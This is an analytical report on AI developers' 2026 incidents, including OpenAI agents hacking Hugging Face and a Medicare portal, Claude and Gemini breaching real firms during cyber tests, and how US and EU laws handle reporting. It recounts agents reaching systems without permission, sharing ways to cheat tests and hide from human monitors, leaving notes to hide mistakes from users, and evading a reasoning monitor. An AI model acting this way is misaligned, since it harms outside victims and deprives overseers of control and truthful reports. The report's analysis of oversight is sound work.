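In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of several models with some of their safeguards switched off. It ran them as agents, which work through a task step by step with software tools, and it meant to keep them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the incident had affected its data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents may have caused the incident.

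OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem before. The chronology in OpenAI's technical report on the incident and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), include the following warnings.

- On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note for other agents on an internal software server. More agents found the notes and replied, and the server became an improvised message board.
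- In late May, an internal team saw agents using the board and, in some instances, reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in a cyber evaluation who were using the board, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue.
- On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents crashed the server. The next day responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They repaired it, which also wiped the board, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.
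- On 8 July, agents regained access to the internet and set up a new board.

The breach began on 11 July, and OpenAI took nine days to learn of its part in it. The first note came on 12 May, 69 days before the company linked the agents' behaviour to an attack on an outsider. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the alert of 27 June, when OpenAI still had two weeks to prevent the breach.

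OpenAI had much of the information it needed, but the company says that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July were unaware of the message board and of what the communication between agents meant. If an evaluator had questioned those leaders on 6 July, they could have described a compromised server and a competent repair, and honestly denied knowing of any unauthorised contact between agents. The team that had watched the board in May and the responders of 27 June would have answered differently.

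Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, argues that the company realised what its models had done only after Hugging Face had gone public. The order of events is right, but OpenAI's investigation began with an alert from its own security tool on 19 July. The alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems, and the company describes that activity as separate from the events that led to Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the company would probably have taken longer to find out. The group also cites OpenAI's admission that its chain-of-thought monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI had monitored the limited internal use of its long-horizon model, but it lacked that protection in a test that deliberately ran models with fewer safeguards. It published its account of the long-horizon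 model on 20 July, the day it discovered its part in the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI measured an earlier change only in hindsight. When it reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure and severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents had both become more frequent during the run. Later checkpoints therefore differed from earlier ones in a way that mattered for safety, and the company had kept the transcripts that showed it. It measured the trend with monitors it had since improved using what it learned from the investigation.

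Outsiders have checked only part of this history. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on six days of work at OpenAI's premises and covered 26 June to 13 July. The sighting in May and the discovery on 19 and 20 July fall outside those dates, so the public relies on OpenAI's account of them. OpenAI says it worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

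### Breaches that Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cyber evaluations for similar cases, and by 24 July it had found three. It disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models had reached the internet because an outside partner's test environments were misconfigured. The earliest incidents happened in April, so Anthropic was unaware of them for 85 to 114 days, depending on the exact date.

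The search covered 141,006 runs and took about a day to find all three incidents. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records since the spring, but the company had not looked at it closely enough. Until July, it watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Six of the runs contained a breach, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about 47%.

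The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July hadn't detected the intrusions either. Anthropic described its review as proactive, which is accurate as far as the victims are concerned. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, objected in a letter to the company that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The objection is strong because the search began in response to a competitor's disclosure.

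The first scan also missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's later alignment assessment describes a much broader scan of about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found all four incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

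This is better evidence than the first search provided, but four known cases are a small test. A scan that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. This calculation also makes the scan look better than it should, because Anthropic already knew what the four incidents looked like.

Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the incidents. On 30 July it had called them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model does not act as its developer intends. The models had mostly written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic assumed they believed it. After re-running parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to dismiss signs that the targets were real. It regretted basing such strong claims on the models' own statements. Its pre-release audits had not indicated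 misalignment this severe. A report from early August could therefore have listed the three known breaches correctly and still understated what they showed about the models.

A gap in one of Anthropic's safeguards lasted eleven months, longer than any of these incidents went unnoticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company disclosed the gap in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with its models. During that time, Anthropic could have truthfully said it had deployed such classifiers.

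### Better detection

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its deployment process, let behavioural problems block a launch even when metrics look good, and give more weight to testers' impressions. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had built evaluations that better distinguish working systems from faulty ones, and that it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems its customers use. Continuous evaluation addresses configuration drift more directly than a test before launch. xAI promised further checks on changes to Grok's prompt, and The Decoder reports that its system prompts have since appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub.

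The measures that followed the breaches of 2026 are more ambitious. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI will alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and automatically pause the work if the problem isn't resolved. OpenAI also plans to monitor its research models' reasoning more and to centralise its response to incidents. A more centralised response might have brought together the people who each had part of the information in May, June and July. Anthropic has deployed a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. It has also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents, and it asks outside partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed.

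Both companies have tested their monitors on past failures. OpenAI replayed situations in which its long-horizon model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. Anthropic found that its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. However, one of its new after-the-fact monitors would have missed the breach by Claude Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. These tests show whether a company would now catch a failure it has already studied, but they give much weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of failure.

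### How long did it take to notice?

The table shows how long each problem had existed before the developer recognised it. Where the developer published only the date of a fix, that date sets an upper limit on this delay.

| Case | Began | Developer noticed | Delay in days | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's system prompt | 14 May 2025 | Same day, to judge by how soon the replies stopped | Under 1 | Conspicuous replies on a public network |
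| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 3 | User feedback and internal signals |
| Claude's foreign characters | 25 August 2025 | By 2 September 2025 | At most 8 | Investigation prompted by user reports |
| Claude's discarded words | 25 or 26 August 2025 | By 4 September 2025 for the first model | At most 10 | Same investigation |
| Claude's routing error | 5 August 2025 | Late August 2025 | About 16 to 26 | User reports |
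| OpenAI agents' message board | 12 May 2026 | Late May 2026, by one team | About 14 | An internal team's observation |
| Hugging Face breach | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 9 | Internal alert, then contact with Hugging Face |
| Three breaches by Claude models | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 85 to 114 for the earliest | Search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Fourth breach by a Claude model | January 2026 | August 2026 or soon after | At least 182 | Assembling transcripts for METR |
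| Long-horizon model | Not stated | Not stated | Unknown | Monitored internal use |
| Classifiers off for contractors | May 2025 | By April 2026 | Up to about 11 months | Not stated |

The average of these figures is not a reliable estimate of the typical delay, because the table omits changes that nobody has found, and those may have the longest delays. Suppose a developer makes 100 harmful changes on one day. Half are conspicuous and take an average of 3 days to find. The other half are subtle, with the same small chance of discovery every day, and take an average of 300 days. After 90 days, the developer will have found the 50 conspicuous changes and about 13 of the subtle ones, leaving about 37 in place. The average delay for the changes it has found will be about 11 days, although the true average for all 100 is about 150 days.

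Selective publication also skews the evidence in the other direction, because developers presumably catch many errors within hours and never write about them, while a breach of another company's systems makes news. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and its post-mortem covered one of them. The table therefore can't show what share of changes developers miss.

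It does suggest which kinds of change developers are likely to miss. Users complained about flattery and foreign characters because these made the product worse for them. A weaker filter might draw fewer complaints than before, because it would also refuse fewer harmless requests, and people who got forbidden help through it would have good reason not to report it. The cheaper filter that Larch's developer installed in March is a change of this kind. User reports exposed most of the faults in released products, but they would be of little use for detecting a weaker filter or a gain in a dangerous ability that ordinary customers never use.

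The number of known cases also depends on how hard a company looks. On 22 July 2026, Anthropic knew of no breaches by its models in these evaluations. Two days later it knew of three, and it knew of four after finding the transcripts its first scan had missed. All four breaches had already happened by 22 July.

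## Do developers disclose the changes they know about?

In July 2026, OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it, and Anthropic disclosed the three breaches by its Claude models within a week of finding them. Other disclosures that summer took much longer, and several came only after a journalist began asking questions. Better monitoring would not have shortened those delays, because they began after the companies knew what had happened.

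### What a developer stands to lose

Disclosure usually harms a developer immediately. Customers may delay purchases, rivals may use the news to sell their own products, and a published admission can help a regulator or a plaintiff. California's attorney general was reportedly investigating the Hugging Face hack by September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, and 15 states had demanded that evidence be preserved. OpenAI was also planning to sell shares to the public, though Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes the plan as delayed.

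A developer that stays silent about a change also risks losing money and goodwill, and its expected loss depends mainly on the chance of being caught. Suppose a developer would lose 10 units of money and goodwill by admitting that it weakened a filter, and 25 if it were caught hiding this. If the chance of being caught is p, the expected loss from silence is 25p, which is less than 10 whenever p is below 0.4. An agent that defaces a public website leaves traces anyone can find, so p may be high. If only a few engineers know about a filter change, p might be 0.05. The expected loss from silence is then 1.25, and the loss from being caught would have to exceed 200 before disclosure became the better choice. The incentive to disclose is therefore weakest for changes that outsiders cannot see, which are also the ones they most need developers to report.

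Legal penalties could make being caught more damaging for developers, but Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, doubts that they do so yet in the United States. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), he said that US transparency laws would not cover OpenAI's recent incidents.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

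After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched billions of its agents' training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the office of Prime Minister Anthony Albanese learned of it nine days after it arrived. Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time.

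OpenAI therefore took at most 54 days to identify the breach and at least another 29 days to tell the government. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese complained about the second delay in particular, but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. Because those systems missed it, the government might never have learned of the breach if OpenAI had said nothing.

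OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and again at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the hearing that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". This suggests OpenAI had waited to find out more. That can justify delaying a public announcement, because publicity about an open security hole invites others to use it, but it hardly justifies not telling the server's owner. Services Australia could still confirm the vulnerability on 15 September, so it had presumably stayed open for the whole four weeks.

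The email was also cautiously worded. OpenAI presented the matter as a security vulnerability and wrote that its review had "found no evidence" that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. That finding is only as reassuring as the records the review relied on, though OpenAI offered to brief the agency and supply supporting evidence.

Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), he also said that the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Ten days later, Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported further cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until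 months after they happened. The disclosures show that the new review is working if most of that time passed before OpenAI discovered the incidents, but they show its earlier reluctance to disclose if it had known about them for most of that time.

Anthropic told the same hearing that a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), which relays a Guardian account. Anthropic may well be right, but the committee had no transcripts of its own to check the claim against. OpenAI later had to notify Australia of a sixth affected government site, which is a reason for some caution.

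### One contractor, four developers

Irregular, a security company, ran cyber tests for several developers, and some of its test environments had internet access by mistake. In May 2026, Google's Gemini model was trying to retrieve information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a protected system at a real company, and in two other cases it used credentials it found in public repositories. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Irregular as saying it notified all the relevant developers in late July. Google confirmed the incidents about seven weeks later, on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

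Google had told the affected companies and, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, the authorities. Google saw no need to tell the public because the hacks had caused no harm, and it compared them to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, as saying "the model acted appropriately". Google said Gemini had stopped each time it identified the systems as real.

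If so, Gemini behaved better than Claude Opus 4.7, which carried on after suspecting that its target was real. But a safety evaluator would still want to know that a model guesses passwords at a company it has not identified, even if it then stops and causes no harm. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) also reports Adkins as saying that the model had believed the websites were part of its test. Gemini could have believed this at first and realised its mistake later. How much it had done by then matters, and outsiders have only Google's description.

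Meta had disclosed its own case in August. It said that its model had not escaped a secure testing space or carried out an advanced cyberattack, but gave less detail about what the model had done. If Meta was among the developers Irregular notified in late July, it took no more than about five weeks to disclose the case.

These cases can be compared unusually directly because OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all had incidents in tests run by the same contractor, which attributed Google's to the same security issues as the others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published their cases without waiting for a newspaper to expose them. Google did not, even though its competitors' disclosures had made it more likely that somebody would ask. The companies evidently had different ideas of what the public should know, so a report that mentions no problems may mean different things depending on which company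 wrote it.

### Security incident or research finding?

OpenAI and its critics disagreed on a similar point after some of the company's agents took over DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming website that anyone could edit. For about two months in 2026, the agents used it as a message board to share ways of cheating on their tests and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits, and about half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a link to a backup.

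Reuters broke the story on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. According to Nolan, unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to say nothing. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but did not say what it had known or when.

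CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI defended its silence about the wiki activity by saying that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. OpenAI also argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web finds some merit in this, because the wiki case does not fit neatly into any category in the European code of practice that OpenAI has signed. But classifying the wiki activity as something other than a security incident cannot explain why OpenAI took four weeks to report the Medicare case, since unauthorised entry into a government server is a security incident by any ordinary definition.

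After the Hugging Face incident, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says OpenAI refused to answer. A refusal misleads people less than a false denial, but only if they hear about it, and Ryan mentioned this one publicly only after Reuters broke the wiki story.

On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out new rules for such cases. An incident need not have caused harm to qualify, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, so a case like Google's could qualify. According to Mint's *OpenAI discloses 6 cases of AI misalignment*, any employee can flag a case. The company's safety and alignment staff then assign it to immediate disclosure, a minor investigation or a larger one, and decide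 whether to publish it. OpenAI says it will favour transparency even when a case's significance is uncertain, but the company itself judges which cases are material.

The six reports include discovery dates, which Financial Express lists. On 9 August OpenAI found an unreleased model inserting unrelated instructions into its task summaries. On 9 July it found models leaving themselves instructions to hide mistakes from users. Two of the cases it found on 25 May were an agent that used somebody's exposed access key without permission and one that uploaded a file to the internet so it could cite it as a source. The upload seems to be the case that The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates to October 2025. If so, OpenAI took about seven months to notice it and almost four more to publish it.

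The table shows how long developers took to disclose what they knew. Disclosure means the first notice to the affected government in the Medicare case and publication in the others.

| Case | Developer knew | Developer disclosed | Delay in days | What preceded disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 20 July 2026 | 21 July | 1 | Hugging Face's own announcement |
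| Three breaches by Claude models | 24 July 2026 | 30 July | 6 | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Medicare portal | By 12 August 2026 | 10 September | At least 29 | OpenAI's review of past runs |
| Unrelated instructions in summaries | 9 August 2026 | 16 September | 38 | New reporting framework |
| Gemini breaches | Late July 2026 | 18 September | About 50 | Questions from a newspaper |
| Instructions to hide mistakes | 9 July 2026 | 16 September | 69 | New reporting framework |
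| Exposed key and uploaded file | 25 May 2026 | 16 September | 114 | New reporting framework |
| German wiki | Weeks before 4 September 2026 | 5 September | Weeks | Reuters report |
| Meta's case | Not stated | August 2026 | Unknown | Irregular's notice in late July |

The two fastest disclosures came when related incidents were already in the news. This timing fits the calculation above, in which a developer has more to lose by staying silent when exposure is likely. It also fits a more innocent explanation, that a company treats a live attack on a known victim as an emergency and an odd transcript as material for a later paper. Until then, OpenAI had saved up its misalignment findings and published several together.

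### Releases without safety documents

New models raise a similar question about what developers need to report. When developers release a model, they normally publish a system card or model card, which describes the model's safety tests. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying that it was not a frontier model and so did not need a separate card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google said that the first version was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available.

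Both replies are reasonable readings of a rule about major launches. But users can still get an experimental model that is as capable as a finished one, or a non-frontier model that behaves worse than the one it replaces. Outsiders also had no results to judge whether GPT-4.1 was too small a step to matter, because OpenAI would normally have published them in the missing card.

A published card can also describe a last-minute safety fix that the evaluators who found the flaw could not verify. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers it had engaged had confirmed this on the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute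 could not run its own tests of the fix.

### Findings published at the developer's expense

Developers have also published damaging facts that outsiders had little chance of discovering. When OpenAI began releasing its Astra model in September 2026, it said its evaluations had found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning reveals about potential misbehaviour. Only OpenAI had the internal results, so it could have described the model's reasoning more vaguely with little risk of being contradicted.

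Anthropic similarly disclosed that its bioweapon filters had not covered contractors' conversations for eleven months. No customer would have noticed the gap, and no outside victim was likely to report it. The company disclosed it slowly but unprompted, in a scheduled Risk Report. Anthropic has also disclosed that it accidentally trained on models' written reasoning, a mistake that weakens its own safety arguments.

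These cases are better evidence of candour than Anthropic's publication of its rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The rewrite dropped the company's commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic deserves some credit for making the change in public, where critics could attack it. But anyone could compare the old and new versions, so the company could hardly have hidden the change unless it stopped publishing the policy. Outsiders can learn from the new text what Anthropic now promises, but much less about whether it would report a hidden fault.

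Self-interest can also explain some candid disclosures. Reporting its failures makes a company look more trustworthy, and alarming findings can support a case for regulation that would also bind its rivals. OpenAI's framework came out when the company badly needed to restore its reputation. The information is still useful, but a developer that discloses to repair its reputation may disclose less once it has done so.

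### Scoring transparency

Independent scores could in principle correct for the attention that scandals get. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models publishes an index of how much developers reveal, most recently in December 2025. It divides transparency into separate indicators and gives one point for each adequate disclosure and none otherwise. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report* applies this scoring to o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI earns one point across the first 29 indicators, which cover training data and computing power, for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. It gets no point for describing its data filtering as "rigorous", because that description doesn't explain what the filtering does.

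Developers earn points for openness, regardless of their conduct. A developer can earn the point on labour practices by admitting that it doesn't know how its data workers are treated, and the point on energy use by explaining what information it lacks and why. This is sensible for an index of transparency, but the scores record what a company has published about a model at one time, including many facts with little bearing on safety, such as the languages in its training data. A developer could score well on all of them and then switch to a weaker filter without telling anyone. OpenAI's single point on those indicators also doesn't show that it hides safety problems, since it may regard its training data as a commercial secret.

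### Why there is no disclosure rate

Developers' openness varies even within one company. OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki for weeks in the same summer it published an unflattering account of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic volunteered more than it had to, but disclosed its contractor gap months after closing it. A developer's past honesty on one subject is weak evidence that it will be honest about another, especially one that outsiders would find harder to discover.

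It would be more useful to know what share of the material safety changes known to developers they disclose. Outsiders can count the disclosures, but they don't know how many changes developers know about. Suppose a developer knows of 20 changes and discloses 8, and journalists uncover 2 of the other 12. The public sees 10 changes, 8 of them disclosed by the developer, and might conclude that the developer discloses 80%. The true figure is 40%. The public record would be the same if the developer had known of only 10 changes and disclosed 8, and journalists had uncovered the other 2.

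One way round this would be to take the incidents that outsiders discovered independently and count how many the company had already disclosed, but that would underestimate how often it discloses. Reporters have little reason to cover an incident that the company has already published, so nearly all the cases that reach the newspapers are ones it had kept quiet. OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after others had reported it, so that case would count against the company in any such estimate. A similar intrusion that OpenAI had disclosed first would probably never enter the sample.

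OpenAI's six reports give little information about whether a developer would report a new checkpoint or a cheaper filter, because they mostly concern what agents did in training and testing. OpenAI also says that the reports are not comprehensive and do not show how often its models misbehave. It could make its framework much more informative by publishing how many cases employees flagged, how many it disclosed and how many it withheld. Outsiders would still have to trust these counts, and they would leave out any change that nobody flagged.

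## What must developers report between releases by law?

In the summer of 2026, developers mostly chose for themselves what to disclose and when. Laws in California and the European Union already set deadlines for some disclosures, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a frontier AI framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

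New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), copies much of this text, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws amount to a de facto national standard because developers offer the same models nationwide.

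The EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how they can comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties. Signatories give a Model Report on each model's risks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

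| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| What triggers a report | New or substantially modified model; critical safety incident; material change to framework | New model; failure of the reasons for accepting its risk; serious incident; framework update | As in California | As in California |
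| Who decides that a model has changed substantially | Developer, under its own framework | Developer at first; AI Office can investigate | Developer, under its own framework | Developer, with a yearly audit from 2028 |
| Deadline | Model: by deployment. Incident: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Framework: 30 days | Model: by release. Incident: 2 to 15 days. Framework: 5 business days | As in California, but 72 hours for most incidents | As in New York |
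| Who receives it | Public; Office of Emergency Services for incidents | AI Office | Public; an office of the Department of Financial Services for incidents | Public; state emergency agency and attorney general for incidents |
| Internal deployment | Confidential summary of any risk assessment every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Partly covered | As in California, but the state must agree to a different schedule | As in New York |
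| Maximum penalty for a false statement | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading answers to formal requests | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

### Who decides that a model has changed?

None of the three state laws defines a substantial modification. Each law requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company determines when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". New York's law requires this description to be "in detail". From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review several of SB 53's definitions every year, but the required review does not cover substantial modification.

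A developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep its criterion for new reports vague. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model Larch had promised a new report whenever the model's score on harmful tasks rose by 50%. February's training tripled that score, so releasing the new version without a report would be a violation. If the framework had mentioned only "significant changes to the overall risk profile", the developer could argue that no report was due.

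The AI Act defines "substantial modification" for AI systems but not for general-purpose models. It uses the term mainly to decide when a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats a provider's further training of its own model as part of the same model's lifecycle. Under the guidelines, another company that modifies the model generally becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

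The Code requires a provider to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, including a change it made itself, has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risk. The provider must also set trigger points in advance for lighter evaluations, based on measures such as elapsed time, training compute or user access. The provider makes the first judgement under these rules, but the AI Office can demand information or run its own evaluation of the model.

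### A relaxed filter

Suppose Larch is on sale in all four jurisdictions, every law is fully in force, and the developer makes only the March change. The new filter misses 8 in 100 harmful requests instead of 2, and the weights have not changed since January.

In California, a developer that relaxed a filter could reasonably say that it hadn't modified the model. SB 53's definition of a frontier model refers to fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but a filter is separate software. Relaxing it isn't a critical safety incident either, and the quarterly summaries cover only internal use. The developer would therefore not have to tell anyone unless its own framework treated the filter as part of the model or promised a certain level of protection. If the framework promised a certain level of protection, the developer would have to keep the promise or change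 the framework, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. It wouldn't have to change a framework that promised only "appropriate safeguards".

The January system card might still give the old figure of 2 in 100. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially misleading statements, but does not expressly require them to correct statements that were true when made. The developer would take a greater legal risk by repeating the figure in April than by leaving the January card uncorrected.

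The result in New York would be the same for now. But the state's new office can consider additional reporting requirements by regulation, so it might be able to require notice of weakened safeguards without a new law. New York and Illinois already require developers to renew a disclosure statement after any material change to its contents. The statement lists owners, addresses and contacts, so a developer might have to report a new contact person but not a new filter that misses four times as many harmful requests. In Illinois, the yearly auditor might discover the new filter later.

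The Code comes closest to requiring notice, because a provider should reassess its framework if systemic risk has changed materially, for example because safety mitigations have become "materially less effective". A fourfold rise in missed requests seems to fit that example, even though the combined risk of 4 successes in 1,000 attempts is below the developer's limit of 5. But the Code's notification rule covers only the framework and its updates, so the developer could complete the reassessment without sending it to the AI Office.

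Whether the developer must update the Model Report depends on how it justified the risk in January. If the justification relied on the filter missing only 2 requests in 100, the change undermines that justification, and the developer should tell the AI Office. If it relied on the limit of 5 successes in 1,000, the developer could argue that the justification still holds. That argument would fail once the February model ran behind the new filter, because the combined risk would be 12 in 1,000, which is above the limit.

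### Incidents that may not count

Developers can face a much shorter deadline for reporting a harmful event that has already happened, but the US definitions are narrow. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights. They also include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

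OpenAI's agent injured nobody when it broke into the Australian Medicare portal, so the breach would probably not count. This helps explain why Tyler Johnston thinks US transparency laws would not cover OpenAI's recent incidents. The German wiki incident comes closer to the definition because the agents shared ways of hiding their behaviour from human monitors, but OpenAI could still have argued that this did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. If the Medicare breach had counted, OpenAI's delay of at least 29 days would have been almost twice California's limit and nearly ten times New York's.

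The reporting periods also start at different points. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot gain time simply by delaying its decision to classify the event as an incident. But the laws do not specify whose knowledge counts when different teams each know some of the facts, as at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack.

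Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the Code's stricter sequence: a first report within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. Signatories must also watch outside sources such as news reports for incidents. According to the Code, information that isn't tracked beforehand may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company notices an incident. For example, OpenAI's server repair in July wiped the agents' message board.

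### Models used only inside the company

In all three states, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so developers need not publish a report for an internal launch. When Larch's developer gave 300 engineers an unfiltered version in April, it would have had to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of the resulting catastrophic risk. The developer would also have to describe in its framework how it assesses such risks, but the law sets no deadline for reassessing them after permissions change.

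Even a quarterly summary can come too late. If a developer starts using a model internally the day after sending a summary and announces it six weeks later, about as long as Anthropic took with Mythos Preview, the next summary will not be due for about another seven weeks.

Outside evaluators can't normally read these summaries, because all three states exempt them from their public-records laws. Late amendments to SB 53 removed risk assessments for internal models from the public disclosures, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The Code covers models that a company is developing or using, but it requires a full risk assessment mainly at market release and after later changes. A recital of the AI Act also suggests that a model used purely for internal processes can fall outside the rules if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's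 rights.

### What an audit would add

Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. California's SB 53 doesn't require annual third-party audits, although an earlier version would have required them from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Cooley (2026) notes that New York's law doesn't require them either.

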